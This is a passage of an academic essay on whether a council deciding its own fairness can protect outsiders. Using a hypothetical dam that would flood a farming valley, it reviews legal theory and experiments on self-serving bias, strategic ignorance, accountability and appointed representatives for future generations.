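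At b = 1, outsiders count for nothing, just as they would under a rule that excluded them. Only then is it strictly true that a self-judged standard may protect outsiders no better than exclusion, as the objection concludes. At b = 0.3 the council still refuses a dam that would cost the farmers 150, whereas a council that ignored them would build it. The strong form of the objection therefore holds only if the discount is very large, and how large it is in practice is a question for experiments. A moderate discount still supports the weaker complaint that the farmers bear losses a fair judge would not have imposed.

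Those losses add up because a discount always makes the council underestimate them. If its errors were random, it would overestimate the farmers' losses about as often as it underestimated them, and over many decisions the valley might come out roughly even. With the discount, ten projects like the dam, each with a loss of 130 to outsiders, would bring the town a gain of 1,000 and the valley a loss of 1,300, and the council would believe that it had acted fairly every time.

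The model adds up gains and losses, which Scanlon's test does not allow. But a similar problem arises if C stands for the heaviest individual complaint against the dam and G for the heaviest individual complaint against not building it. A judge who discounts the farmer's complaint will sometimes find it unreasonable to reject the dam when rejecting it is reasonable.

Suppose the farmers in the model judged the case with the same bias. They would discount the town's gains by 30 percent, so a gain of 100 would look like 70, and they would block projects that caused them losses between 70 and 100, which a fair judge would approve. Handing the decision to the people it affects would reverse the bias rather than remove it.

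### Would a vote correct the bias?

Cabrera thinks political participation matters mainly, though not solely, because it helps people protect their rights. He would therefore judge giving the farmers a vote by what it did for them, which would be very little if the villagers' votes cancelled theirs out. He is especially concerned with persistent minorities, groups that lose nearly every vote. A small island threatened by rising seas might win representation in a global assembly, but larger countries could still outvote it on climate policy. The same could happen to outsiders under a proposal he mentions by the political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, which would let them elect about 27 percent of the United States' representatives, based on the country's economic weight.

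Cabrera gives two reasons why people need some way to take part even under wise and neutral rulers. First, such rulers would still lack "insider's wisdom" about how a proposal would affect people's lives, which is close to Benhabib's point about listening. Second, rulers stay sensitive to people's interests only if those people can challenge and punish them. He allows that an undemocratic government could in principle protect everyone's rights, but thinks such a government is very unlikely to appear and that its protections would be fragile.

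So he recommends combining many forms of pressure, including elections, a free press, protest, courts and ombudsmen. He doesn't claim to know which combination would be enough, but presumes that the more of these people have, the better they can protect themselves. He also wants constitutions to put basic rights beyond the reach of a majority. These rights can depend on others. A right to life is hard to secure without adequate housing, and adequate housing is hard to secure without legal tenure, so the constitution may need to protect all three. The farmers' homes would probably be protected, while a townsman's favourite fishing spot in the valley would not.

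In the model, a right of this kind limits some of the losses that the council may impose, whatever it believes about G. This is an improvement, because the council can no longer justify taking a farmer's home by pointing to a large enough saving on water bills. But someone has to interpret the right, and a council that discounts the farmers' losses may also decide that compensation has fully met their right to housing, or that the right was never meant to cover a case like this. The limit therefore works only if somebody else can say when the council has exceeded it, so Cabrera favours courts where individuals can bring complaints directly, such as the European Court of Human Rights.

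He would go further and build larger political communities that include both sides, which in the long run would make many outsiders members. He thinks a world of separate sovereign states naturally encourages people to favour their own. His argument supports this proposal only if a narrower remedy, such as a court with power over both counties, would protect the farmers less well.

### No one should judge their own cause

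The old legal maxim for this problem is *nemo iudex in sua causa*, "no one should be judge in their own cause." Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, traces its classic statement to the Justinian Code. The leading English precedent is *Bonham's Case* of 1610, in which a college of physicians claimed the power to fine and imprison people who practised medicine without its licence, and kept part of the fines. The judge, Edward Coke, objected that this made the college both judge and party.

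Vermeule finds two justifications for the maxim in Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes presumed that people act for their own benefit, so a man who judges his own case will probably judge it wrongly. But even if he were perfectly fit to judge, Hobbes thought, fairness would require giving the other side the same privilege, and if both sides may judge, neither can settle the matter. The fairness argument is important here because it doesn't depend on b, so the farmers could make it even to a council with no bias.

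James Madison, a framer of the United States Constitution, came closer to the argument from partial judgment. He wrote that a man's interest in his own cause would "certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". Madison thus considered bias certain even in a man who keeps his integrity. He applied the maxim to legislatures, where a majority votes on laws that affect its own interests. The town does the same when it votes on the dam.

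Vermeule, a legal scholar, calls the maxim a misleading half-truth. American public bodies routinely break it. In many states, legislators draw their own districts and set their own pay. Federal judges decide lawsuits about judges' salaries. When a Supreme Court justice is asked to withdraw from a case because of bias, that justice decides the request, and no one can appeal the decision. Vermeule thinks that the maxim, if it is a principle at all, consists mostly of exceptions.

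Vermeule thinks that some violations of the rule against judging one's own case are unavoidable. Someone must have the last word, and whoever has it also decides how far their own power extends. He quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who makes this point against people who defend courts as neutral checks on legislatures. Waldron argues that unless appeals go on for ever, the members of the final court will be ruling on whether their own view is acceptable.

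This reply is weaker in the dam case than in disputes about constitutional power. A panel from a third county would have the last word on whether the town had answered the farmers, and would have to decide the limits of its own authority, but it wouldn't get the water. If the town judged the dispute itself, it would be ruling on water it stands to gain. Removing that interest has some value even if every final judge has some interest in being powerful.

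Vermeule's examples of institutions that only look impartial are more troubling for the farmers. Many people want independent commissions to draw electoral districts, but politicians create those commissions and can interfere with them. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate removed the chair of one such commission after the governor accused her of favouring the other party. Independent decision-makers can also be biased. Vermeule cites the American lawyer James Landis, who argued in 1938 that judges free from current politics often applied the opinions of an earlier period. A panel chosen by the town might favour the town, and one staffed by retired water engineers might favour building dams.

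Vermeule holds that using an impartial judge may do more harm than good, even when one is available. An outside body costs money and may know less than the people it judges. It may also weaken an institution that needs independence, or make officials less willing to act. These concerns apply to the town, whose council knows the state of its pipes better than any panel would and might stop repairing anything if every project led to a hearing in the next county. When an arrangement lets people judge their own cause, Vermeule therefore asks whether anyone could avoid the conflict and whether avoiding it would do more good than harm overall.

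A town deciding whether to accept outside review compares the cost to itself with the benefit to the farmers, and the bias affects this comparison too. Suppose a panel would cost the town 80 in fees and delays and save the farmers losses of 100. With b = 0.3, the council discounts that benefit by 30%, to 70, and sincerely concludes that the panel isn't worth having.

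## What do experiments show about fairness judgments when the other side cannot reply?

The council's 30 percent discount was an invented number. To test whether honest people favour their own side, economists and psychologists give them a dispute to judge or money to divide, and check whether what they consider fair depends on which side they are on.

In an early experiment, David Messick and Keith Sentis (1979) told some people that they had worked ten hours at a task while somebody else worked seven, and told others the reverse. Everyone learned that the seven-hour worker had received $25, and had to say what the ten-hour worker should get. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that people in the ten-hour role answered $35.24 on average, and people in the seven-hour role $30.29.

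Equal hourly pay would have been about $35.71, and equal pay regardless of hours would have been $25. The ten-hour workers came very close to the hourly rule, while the seven-hour workers' average fell about halfway between the two rules. Both rules are respectable, so people can favour themselves by leaning towards whichever one suits them, which helps explain why the bias is hard to notice.

### One lawsuit file, two readings

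In the best-known test, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues randomly paired people as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both sides read the same file of testimony and witness reports. Before bargaining, each person guessed what a judge had awarded after reading that file, with a bonus for a close guess, and wrote down what they considered a fair settlement. The pairs then had 30 minutes to settle while legal fees mounted for both sides. If they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 took effect.

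Across the team's experiments with this case, plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. Each side guessed before hearing from the other, so these guesses resemble a council's view of the valley before any farmer has spoken.

The 1995 experiment varied when people learned which side they were on. When they knew before reading the file, 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 percent when they found out afterwards. Both groups had the same reasons to bargain hard, so greed at the bargaining table can't explain the difference, which must come from how they read the file. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias results from selective evaluation of information.

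This is a problem for the council, because it knows it represents the town before it reads the engineer's report. Babcock and her coauthors noticed the same limit on their finding, since a real motorcyclist knows from the moment of the crash that he will be the plaintiff.

If two people read the same pages and one expects $40,000 and the other $20,000, at least one of them is wrong, but the gap between their guesses alone doesn't show which. The gap also doesn't measure how much people discount outsiders' losses, because the students were predicting a judge's decision, not weighing someone else's loss against their own gain.

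### Warnings and lists

In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues report, telling people about the bias did not change its size or the number of settlements. People who had learned about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. A seminar on self-serving judgment might therefore make the councillors more suspicious of the farmers but no fairer.

The participants in the 1997 experiment were 98 MBA students, 70 from the University of Chicago and 28 from the University of Pennsylvania, whose results counted towards their grades in a negotiation class. Half read in a note that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. They were asked to list the weaknesses in their own case, and nobody on the other side saw the list.

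| | No list | List of own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average gap between the two predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine of the pairs without the list failed to settle, compared with one of the pairs with it. The remaining gap of $4,676 was smaller than its standard error, so the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. Students who had made the list were about as likely to underrate their own case as to overrate it.

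If this result carries over, a council could correct much of its bias in one evening by listing the weaknesses in its own case, without hearing from any farmers, which would seriously weaken the objection. But the students had two advantages. Their file contained the other party's testimony, so they knew what the weaknesses were, whereas a council that has never heard from the valley can list only those it has thought of. The students also had a selfish reason to be realistic, because somebody else would rule on the case and the note reminded them that the ruling might go against them. A council that has the last word on its own justification doesn't face that risk.

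The experiment was also small. A later review, *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014), describes the bias as generally persisting despite experience and attempts to correct it, based partly on work by Babcock and her collaborators. That description fits the failed warnings much better than the lists. The safest reading is probably that making people produce the opposing arguments sometimes reduces the bias, while exhorting them does not.

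### How solid is the bias?

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. As in the original, people who knew their role before reading the case settled less often, but the effect was much smaller. They also ran a Bayesian analysis to compare the original effect with no effect at all, and it gave most of the credibility to no effect. They nonetheless call the replication a success because the effect went in the same direction and the way people weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements. This seems a little generous. The gap between the 1995 figures of 28 and 6 percent is probably too large, and it is a poor basis for estimating how badly a council will misjudge.

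The broader finding that taking a side changes how people judge evidence has more support. Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, had people act as prosecutor or defence counsel and then predict the court's ruling. Their predictions still favoured the assigned side after they stopped playing the role, even though they expected a substantial payment for accuracy. The proposed explanation is that people interpret evidence so that it forms a consistent picture. Once they favour one outcome, they play down whatever doesn't fit and see the case as less mixed than it was.

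The same article describes an unpublished study by Simon, Stenstrom and Read that comes closer to a sincere council. Participants investigated a cheating case on behalf of either the university or the student and were told to be fair and objective. Their judgments still leaned towards the side they had investigated for.

Lawyers seem no less prone to self-serving judgments. Spamann (2024) cites evidence that practising lawyers' predictions favour their own clients, but notes that lawyers choose which side to work for, so they may take cases they already believe in. *More Than a Feelin'* describes a study that removes that explanation, in which Eigen and Listokin randomly assigned law students to sides in moot court competitions. The students judged that both the evidence and the moral value of their arguments strongly supported their assigned side. Stark and Milyavsky ran a similar exercise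 with 468 students from twelve American law schools, building on earlier findings that lawyers and law students are on average overconfident and self-serving about fairness when they represent a client.

The cheating study is more relevant to the farmers' case because a council, unlike an advocate, is not supposed to take a side. However, it also has the least published detail.

Contact with the other side appears to reduce self-serving bias in judgments of fairness. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, ran bargaining experiments in which failing to agree led to a strike that cost both parties money. People's ideas of a fair outcome favoured their own side, but less so after the negotiation than before it. A decision-maker who never meets the people affected would keep the larger bias seen before negotiation.

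### Choosing not to know

Everyone in the lawsuit experiments had the complete case file, but a council can also decide how much evidence to collect. If it never commissions a survey of the valley, it can truthfully say that nothing it read suggested great hardship there.

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007) tested this kind of avoidance in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*. They used a version of the dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. In the plain version, the allocator chose between two options:

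- Option A paid the allocator $6 and the recipient $1.
- Option B paid each of them $5.

About three quarters of the allocators chose B, giving up a dollar so that a stranger would get four more.

In the next version, the allocator still received $6 from A and $5 from B, but the recipient's payoffs were hidden. A coin toss had determined whether they were the same as before or reversed, which would make A better for both. The allocator could find out by clicking a button, which was free, and the recipient would never learn whether the allocator had clicked. Nearly half the allocators did not click. When the payoffs were the same as before, 63 percent of allocators chose A, compared with 26 percent when the recipient's payoffs were visible from the start.

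If the allocators in the plain game had cared about the recipient, most of those in the second game would have clicked to look. Many seem to have cared only about not knowingly taking $6 at someone else's expense. The researchers therefore call the apparent preference for fairness illusory, though "fragile" might be a better word, since many allocators did look and then chose the equal split.

In another of their treatments, two allocators shared one recipient, and the unequal outcome happened only if both chose it, so either could prevent it alone. About 65 percent chose the selfish option. Each could tell themselves that the other might stop it, and members of a council of nine can tell themselves this even more easily.

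*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of the later experiments, covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. About 40 percent of people avoided easily available information about how their choice would affect someone else. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when the experimenter supplied it. The meta-analysis confirms the effect found in the original study, though at a smaller size, and provides much stronger evidence than that study, whose groups were very small.

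The meta-analysis also found that people who chose to look were about seven percentage points more generous than people who received the information without asking, presumably in part because generous people are more likely to look. Some of those who don't look would have taken the money anyway, so giving them the facts won't make all of them allocate it fairly.

Whether allocators stay ignorant of the recipient's payoffs depends heavily on the default. Zachary Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, varied what happened if the allocator did nothing. When allocators had to click to see the payoffs, 45 percent stayed ignorant. That share fell to 25 percent when they had to click to choose either option, and to 3 percent when they would see the payoffs unless they clicked to hide them.

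This suggests that if the council has a duty to justify its decision about the dam, it should also have a duty to find out the facts. Judging the council only on how well it reasoned from the facts it had would reward it for having few. It also suggests that the survey should go ahead unless the council votes to cancel it, so that councillors would have to avoid the facts openly. Very few of Grossman's allocators were willing to do the equivalent even in private.

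### Explaining without hearing an answer

James Andreoni and Justin Rao (2011) came closest to testing a justification that outsiders cannot answer. In *The Power of Asking*, one person divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, who had to accept the split. The researchers varied whether nobody, only the recipient, only the allocator, or both could send a message.

Allocators gave more whenever the recipient could speak. When only the allocator could speak, allocators gave significantly less than in any other condition, including the one in which nobody spoke.

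The objection to self-judged standards was only that they might protect outsiders no better than leaving them out. In this experiment, the silent party ended up worse off when the other side could explain itself than when there was no communication at all. One possible reason is that an explanation substitutes for money. Someone who has written a friendly note about needing the cash may feel they have already treated the recipient decently. A council could feel the same after sending the valley a well-written letter.

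Still, the experiment doesn't show that a duty of justification backfires, because the allocators were only permitted to explain their choices. Nobody required them to give good reasons, or any reasons, and the recipient had no accepted standard for calling an excuse poor. The result is evidence against the idea that explaining is harmless and might as well be encouraged, but it is weaker evidence about an obligation that someone enforces.

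Recipients' requests increased giving even though recipients couldn't refuse the money, punish the allocator or vote. Andreoni and Rao think asking worked largely by increasing empathy. They support this with a further treatment that put allocators in the recipient's position before they chose. Giving was then much the same as when recipients could ask, even though the recipients were silent. So some of the benefit of a hearing may be available without one, if the decision-maker imagines the other side vividly enough. Benhabib would doubt that a council could do this for people it has never met. Dividing $10 hardly tests her point, since all the participants already know what $10 is worth.

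Even a reply that comes too late to change the division can make allocators more generous. In *Anticipated Verbal Feedback Induces Altruistic Behavior*, Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson (2008) let recipients write to the allocator after learning how the money had been divided, and the allocators knew this in advance. The share of allocators who gave nothing fell from about 40 percent to about 20 percent, and the share who split the money equally rose from about 30 percent to about 50 percent. The messages came too late to inform the allocators' choices, so people apparently behave better when they expect to hear what the other person thinks of them.

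These results support giving the farmers a voice, in a form that is fairly easy to provide. They don't support a vote in particular, because nobody in either experiment could vote.

### When having to give reasons improves them

A duty of justification is a form of what psychologists call accountability, the expectation that one will have to explain one's judgments to somebody. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a research review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999), found that accountability sometimes makes people think harder and more self-critically, sometimes makes no difference, and sometimes makes a bias worse. It helps most when people learn that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion, and when they don't know the audience's views. The audience must also be reasonably well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask,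 and be more interested in how people reached the decision than in what they decided.

A 1983 experiment by Tetlock shows why it matters when people learn that they must justify a judgment. Participants read evidence from a murder case, with the incriminating and exonerating evidence in varying order. Those who did not expect to explain their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify it did not. People who learned this only after reading were as biased as those who never had to explain, because they had already taken in the evidence and could not read it afresh, however conscientious they were.

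If people have also committed themselves to a view, the demand for reasons can make matters worse. Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger (1989) asked people for their opinions on political issues. Some expected to defend their views to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to a person whose politics they didn't know. Their thinking varied with the audience:

- With an audience whose views they knew, they shifted their own opinions towards it.
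- With an audience whose views they didn't know, they thought in more complex ways and anticipated objections from several directions.
- If they had already stated a position, they spent their effort on shoring it up.

The last result gives some support to Owen's demand that the town consider the farmers before it decides. A council that votes for the dam and then writes its reasons is in the same position as Tetlock's committed participants. Its document may be long, thoughtful in tone and sincere, yet contain only arguments for the dam.

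The findings about audiences are less convenient for Owen. The council has two audiences. Its voters can remove it, and it knows they want cheap water. The farmers may read its reasons but can do nothing to it. On this evidence, a councillor's opinions will tend to drift towards the voters' before the meeting, so the explanation given to the valley will reflect views already adjusted to the voters. Giving the farmers' questions more weight would mean making the council expect to answer them in person, early on, to people whose reaction it can't predict.

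Accountability also can't give people information they don't have. A council that has avoided surveying the valley may work very hard and still rely on the wrong information. Lerner and Tetlock stress that accountability reduces only biases that come from too little effort or self-criticism, and can amplify others. For example, people who expect to explain themselves try to use everything in front of them, so they give more weight to irrelevant details.

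### A vote that protected people who had none

Some evidence goes against the pessimistic view. In *Cooperating with the Future*, Oliver Hauser, David Rand, Alexander Peysakhovich and Martin Nowak (2014) designed a game in which people who couldn't speak, vote, reward or punish depended completely on others who could.

Five players, representing one generation, shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next group of five. If they took more, every later group got nothing. So a player who took the sustainable share of 10 gave up 10 units for strangers who could never repay them.

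When each player decided separately, the groups almost always destroyed the pool. Most players behaved well, but the pool was lost because a minority took far more than the sustainable share. Even a small excess can destroy it. If four players take 10 and the fifth takes 11, the total is 51 and the pool is lost.

In another version, the five players voted by each proposing an amount, and everyone then took the median proposal. Groups now consistently preserved the pool. If four players propose 10 and one proposes 20, the median is still 10, so the greedy player's proposal has no effect. Voting also reassured players who were willing to hold back only if others did. But when some players could ignore the vote, it no longer saved the pool.

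This is a counterexample to the claim that people without a say can't rely on those who have one. The later groups had no representatives and no hearing, and nobody owed them an explanation, but they still did well. The result fits Dana and his colleagues' plain game, where most people also chose fairly when they could see the consequences.

Voting helps outsiders, however, only if the majority already wants to treat them well. Suppose three of the five players propose 20. The median is then 20, the group takes all 100 units, and the two moderate players have to join in. Voting worked by restraining a selfish minority, but in the town the majority wants the dam. A vote among townspeople would protect the valley from a few greedy landowners, but not from 6,050 people who would all like cheaper water and sincerely think they have made a fair case for it.

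The game also left very little to interpret. Everyone knew the sustainable amount, and nobody could persuade themselves that taking 15 units would be fine. In the lawsuit experiments, people had to find the right answer in 27 pages of conflicting testimony, and their judgments differed by role. The dam looks more like the lawsuit, because the town can easily interpret what a farm is worth, or whether the lake is really too far away, in its own favour. If the county had a fixed rule against flooding inhabited land, the town's vote might look more like Hauser's game.

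### What a $10 game can show about a government

The sums in these experiments are tiny, and most participants are students or anonymous volunteers. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that their own bargainers never met again, represented only themselves and had no precedent to worry about. They add that students who guessed the study's purpose may have acted as they thought litigants would, although the researchers used grades and money to discourage this.

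Babcock and Loewenstein also review a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides commonly cited salaries in comparable districts, and each tended to count as comparable the districts that supported its position. The negotiators were experienced and were bargaining over real money. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to sides, and a union may cite a well-paid district as a tactic without believing that it is the fairest comparison. The field study shows that the pattern occurs in practice, but the experiments are better evidence that taking a side causes it.

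These figures don't show how biased a government would be. A council has engineers, lawyers, minutes and a local newspaper, any of which might help catch a mistake that a student in an experiment would make. It also has much more at stake than a dollar, years in which to commit itself to a plan, and a staff that can divide the work so that no one person is responsible for knowing about the valley. These differences have opposing effects, and small games cannot settle which are stronger. The experiments probably understate the bias of real institutions in one respect, since their recipients are usually people much like the allocator, recruited in the same way, while the farmers are strangers in another county.

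The differences that experiments found between procedures are more likely to hold in other settings than the exact percentages. Experimenters changed one thing at a time and found that people judged differently if they learned later which side they were on, were shown the facts by default, expected a reply, or knew beforehand that they would have to explain themselves. A town or a firm could test each of these changes on its own decisions. For example, it could commission surveys automatically for half its projects and check whether the plans changed.

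None of these experiments compared decision-makers who must certify that their own choice meets a standard of fairness with decision-makers who face no standard. Andreoni and Rao's allocators came closest, but nobody gave them a standard or asked them to declare that they had met one. The objection depends on that comparison, which would not be hard to run. One group of allocators would divide the money as they liked, while another would first have to sign a statement that the recipient could not reasonably reject the division.

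## Can a representative speak for people who did not choose one?

If allocators behave better when the other side can speak, the town might arrange for someone to speak for the valley without giving the valley a vote. The councillors could try to imagine what a farmer would say, or they could appoint a *stand-in*, meaning a representative whom the farmers did not choose and cannot dismiss. An uninvited advocate, such as a river charity, could also claim to speak for the farmers. If the farmers have no way to disown that advocate, it is a stand-in too.

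### Imagining what outsiders would say

*Democratic Deliberation Within*, an article Goodin published in 2000, addresses the problem that millions of people cannot all talk to each other. It proposes a way to include people that takes much less effort than a worldwide vote. His later book, *Reflective Democracy*, suggests that people imagine themselves in the position of others they have heard or read about, and ask what those others would say about a proposal. A councillor could do this for a farmer, or for the farmer's great-grandchildren, who can't attend a meeting.

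Goodin's method depends on what the councillor has heard or read, so he wants people to be much better informed about each other's lives. But the method has no outside test of whether the councillor has imagined the farmer correctly, so it is open to Benhabib's complaint about reasoning on someone else's behalf.

Some evidence suggests that private reflection changes minds. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that the jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. They conclude that internal reflection may matter far more than theorists of deliberation usually assume. However, the information came first, when the jurors had the most to learn, and other people supplied it. The result suggests that a councillor can do a lot of useful thinking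 alone after reading a good survey of the valley, but not that she could do without the survey.

Experiments that ask people to imagine future generations have had mixed results:

- Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, had people choose between keeping money and sparing those who came after them a loss. Some first took the next person's place and said what they wanted the current person to do. They were 15.8 percent more likely to choose the option that spared later people.
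- Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, asked half of the people in a Taiwanese online survey to imagine future generations by answering five open questions. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11 percent. Nobody in the survey had to pay the tax.
- Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 1,654 American parents a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from a person in the future, or one that seemed to come from their own future child. Both letters increased concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations.

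The last result suggests that vivid imagination may not be enough, since parents felt more for people in the future but gave them nothing extra. Kuo and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which imagining future generations did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations. Shahen's game has the same weakness as the $10 games, because nobody had to work out what an unfamiliar person valued.

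### Who decides whether an advocate speaks for the valley?

A charity that speaks at a council meeting for people who did not choose it may know more about their valley than any councillor, but it also has its own views about rivers. In *The Representative Claim* (2010), the political theorist Michael Saward analyses such cases by treating representation as a claim that people make and others may accept or reject, rather than a status that only an election can give.

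On Saward's account, someone makes a claim by telling an audience that a would-be representative stands for a group. The claim always includes a picture of the group that is less varied than the real people. The charity might tell the council that it speaks for families who have farmed the valley for generations and would never leave. But one farmer may have been trying to sell her farm for ten years, and would rather have a spokesman who asks for a better price.

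For Saward, a claim to represent others is good if enough of the people it concerns accept it, in conditions where they can hear rival claims and are free to reject this one. Their acceptance is always provisional. He thinks a theorist can't make this judgment for them.

Laura Montanaro, in *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, applies a similar idea to Oxfam, Amnesty International and the musician Bono. On standard theories of democratic representation, voters authorise a representative by electing her and then hold her to account. None of these actors meets either condition, so under those theories they are not democratic representatives, however much good they do. Montanaro replies that people can also authorise an organisation by joining it or giving it money, and hold it to account by leaving or publicly denouncing it.

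Montanaro distinguishes the people whose interests are at stake from the people who authorise the organisation. If the charity's members and donors all live in the town and care mainly about trout, the charity answers to them and not to the farmers. In *Who Elected Oxfam?*, she concludes that self-appointed representatives can represent others democratically but don't always do so.

An advocate may also help create the group she speaks for. Montanaro argues in *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination* that people can determine who they are as a group by accepting or rejecting claims made on their behalf. The farmers may never have thought of themselves as "the valley" until the charity used the phrase. If they then hold a meeting and send the charity away, they have started to act together.

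Both tests work reasonably well for the farmers, who can read the newspaper and write to it. They can disown the charity without having a vote in the town. Neither test works for people who can't respond to the charity's claim, such as a baby in the valley or someone who will be born there in 2150. They would be silent whether the charity was right about their interests or badly wrong.

In these cases somebody else, usually the advocate's audience, has to decide whether to believe her. If the audience is the council, it can choose which advocate to invite and whose account of the valley to believe. A council that wants the dam will probably find an advocate who asks for generous compensation more reasonable than one who says the valley is irreplaceable, and it may sincerely think so. The original objection then applies earlier, to the choice of advocate, because the council is now judging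 who may speak for outsiders as well as whether it has answered them.

Competition between advocates might help, because if one charity exaggerates how many farmers want to stay, another can correct it. But advocates compete to persuade the council, so the one with the most accurate account of what the unborn need won't necessarily win. Sometimes the people represented can judge their representative later. A woman of 20 can criticise what a guardian did for her when she was five, and a guardian who expects this may take more care. A councillor in office now won't live to hear criticism from people born in 2150.

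### Why a stand-in is not a way of taking part

Suppose the council avoids these problems and appoints someone excellent to speak for people not yet born in the valley. Lagerspetz thinks this might improve the moral quality of the council's decisions but would not be a form of participation, because representation is a way of taking part only when the represented can authorise their representatives. He adds that the unborn have no right to a representative, and that appointing one is just one arrangement that present people might find useful.

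The argument can be set out as follows.

1. To take part in a decision through someone else, a person must be able to regard what that representative does as done on her authority.
2. She can do so only if she gave the representative authority or is able to withdraw it.
3. People with a stand-in have done neither and can do neither.
4. So they do not take part in a decision when their stand-in does.

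Premise 2 is the most open to objection. A guardian can sign a contract for a child, and the law treats the signature as the child's, although the child never authorised it. But it would be strange to say that the child took part in the negotiations. The guardian's power comes from the law or a court, and it exists to protect someone who can't yet act for herself.

An ordinary election is a harder case for the argument. A voter whose candidate lost did not choose her representative and can't dismiss him on her own. If she nonetheless takes part through him, individual authorisation isn't necessary. The best reply is that she had the same chance as everyone else to choose the representative, and will have another chance to remove him. People with a stand-in have neither chance. So premise 2 needs a small change. It should require that a person have a fair share in choosing or removing the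 representative, even if she loses.

The argument seems sound with that repair, but how much it matters depends on why participation is valuable. For Forst, a stand-in can't replace the farmers' own right to ask for reasons. If participation is valuable mainly as protection, as Cabrera thinks, a stand-in who protected people well would give them most of what they need. The same is true for Scanlon, who proposed trustees to judge principles on behalf of animals.

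The argument also applies differently to the farmers and the unborn. Appointing a representative for people born in 2150 takes no choice away from them, because they could never have chosen one. The farmers could meet one evening and choose a delegate, so if the council picks someone for them, it can't claim that asking them was impossible. An appointed representative is therefore easiest to justify for the people who are least able to say whether she is doing her job.

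### Negotiating with an imaginary future person

Lagerspetz says only that stand-ins might improve decisions. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested whether they do, using students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan. The researchers arranged the students in chains of three-person groups. The groups in a chain entered the same room one after another, and each group had ten minutes to choose one of two sums of money and agree on how to divide it.

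The first group could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). If it took A, both sums fell by 900 yen for every later group in the chain. If it took B, the next group faced the same choice as the first. Five groups that all chose B would receive 2,700 yen each, or 13,500 in total, while five that all chose A would receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and nothing, or 9,000 in total. Later groups had no way to reward or punish earlier ones.

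In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group received a card instructing her to negotiate for the groups that followed rather than for herself. The researchers called her the "imaginary future generation". Her pay still depended on her own group's choice, so she lost money if she succeeded. The people she represented hadn't picked her and couldn't speak to her.

| | No stand-in | One stand-in per group |
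|---|---|---|
| Groups | 25 | 35 |
| Groups that chose B | 7 (28%) | 21 (60%) |
| Average number of B choices in a chain of five groups | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| First groups that chose B | 1 of 5 | 5 of 7 |
| Average length of discussion | 211 seconds | 351 seconds |

The difference between 28 and 60 percent is large, and the researchers report it as statistically significant (p = 0.019). But their test treats the 60 groups as independent, when they formed only twelve separate chains. Each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, and those choices changed how much money was left. Among the first groups in the chains, which had no predecessors, the difference is in the same direction, but there are far too few of these groups to be conclusive.

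The stand-in was also one of the three people who decided, so the groups might have changed their choices just because one member had switched sides. But the stand-ins apparently persuaded other members too. By the end, 54 percent of the ordinary members in groups with a stand-in personally favoured B, compared with 28 percent of members in groups without one.

They may have done this partly by making sure that someone raised the subject. In 18 of the 25 groups without a stand-in, no member favoured B at all. *Imaginary future generations* (Timilsina, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed recordings of the same discussions and found that groups also did better when a member volunteered to open the conversation from a neutral standpoint. Groups with either a stand-in or a neutral opener considered a wider range of ideas. Because the reanalysis used the same students, it is not a replication,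 but it suggests that a council might get some of the benefit of a stand-in from a chairman who refuses to let the first proposal through without discussion.

Ten of the 33 stand-ins whose final opinions the researchers could identify favoured A, which took money from the people they were supposed to represent. Each stand-in was about 300 yen better off if the group took A and split the money equally, and faced no consequence for favouring it, whereas an elected delegate might lose her seat.

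Kamijo and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The participants were Japanese students taking instructions from professors, and may have played the role as they thought the professors wanted. They could also see the people who would come after them sitting in the waiting room, whereas people making decisions for the year 2150 cannot see those who will be alive then.

### What happened when others tried it

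*Intergenerational sustainability and the degree of capitalism in the society* (Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo, 2016) reports on the same game played in Bangladesh by 504 adults, some in the capital, Dhaka, and others in farming villages in the north. Saijo had also worked on the Japanese experiment, so the replication was not fully independent. Half of the groups had a member the researchers called a "ministry of future".

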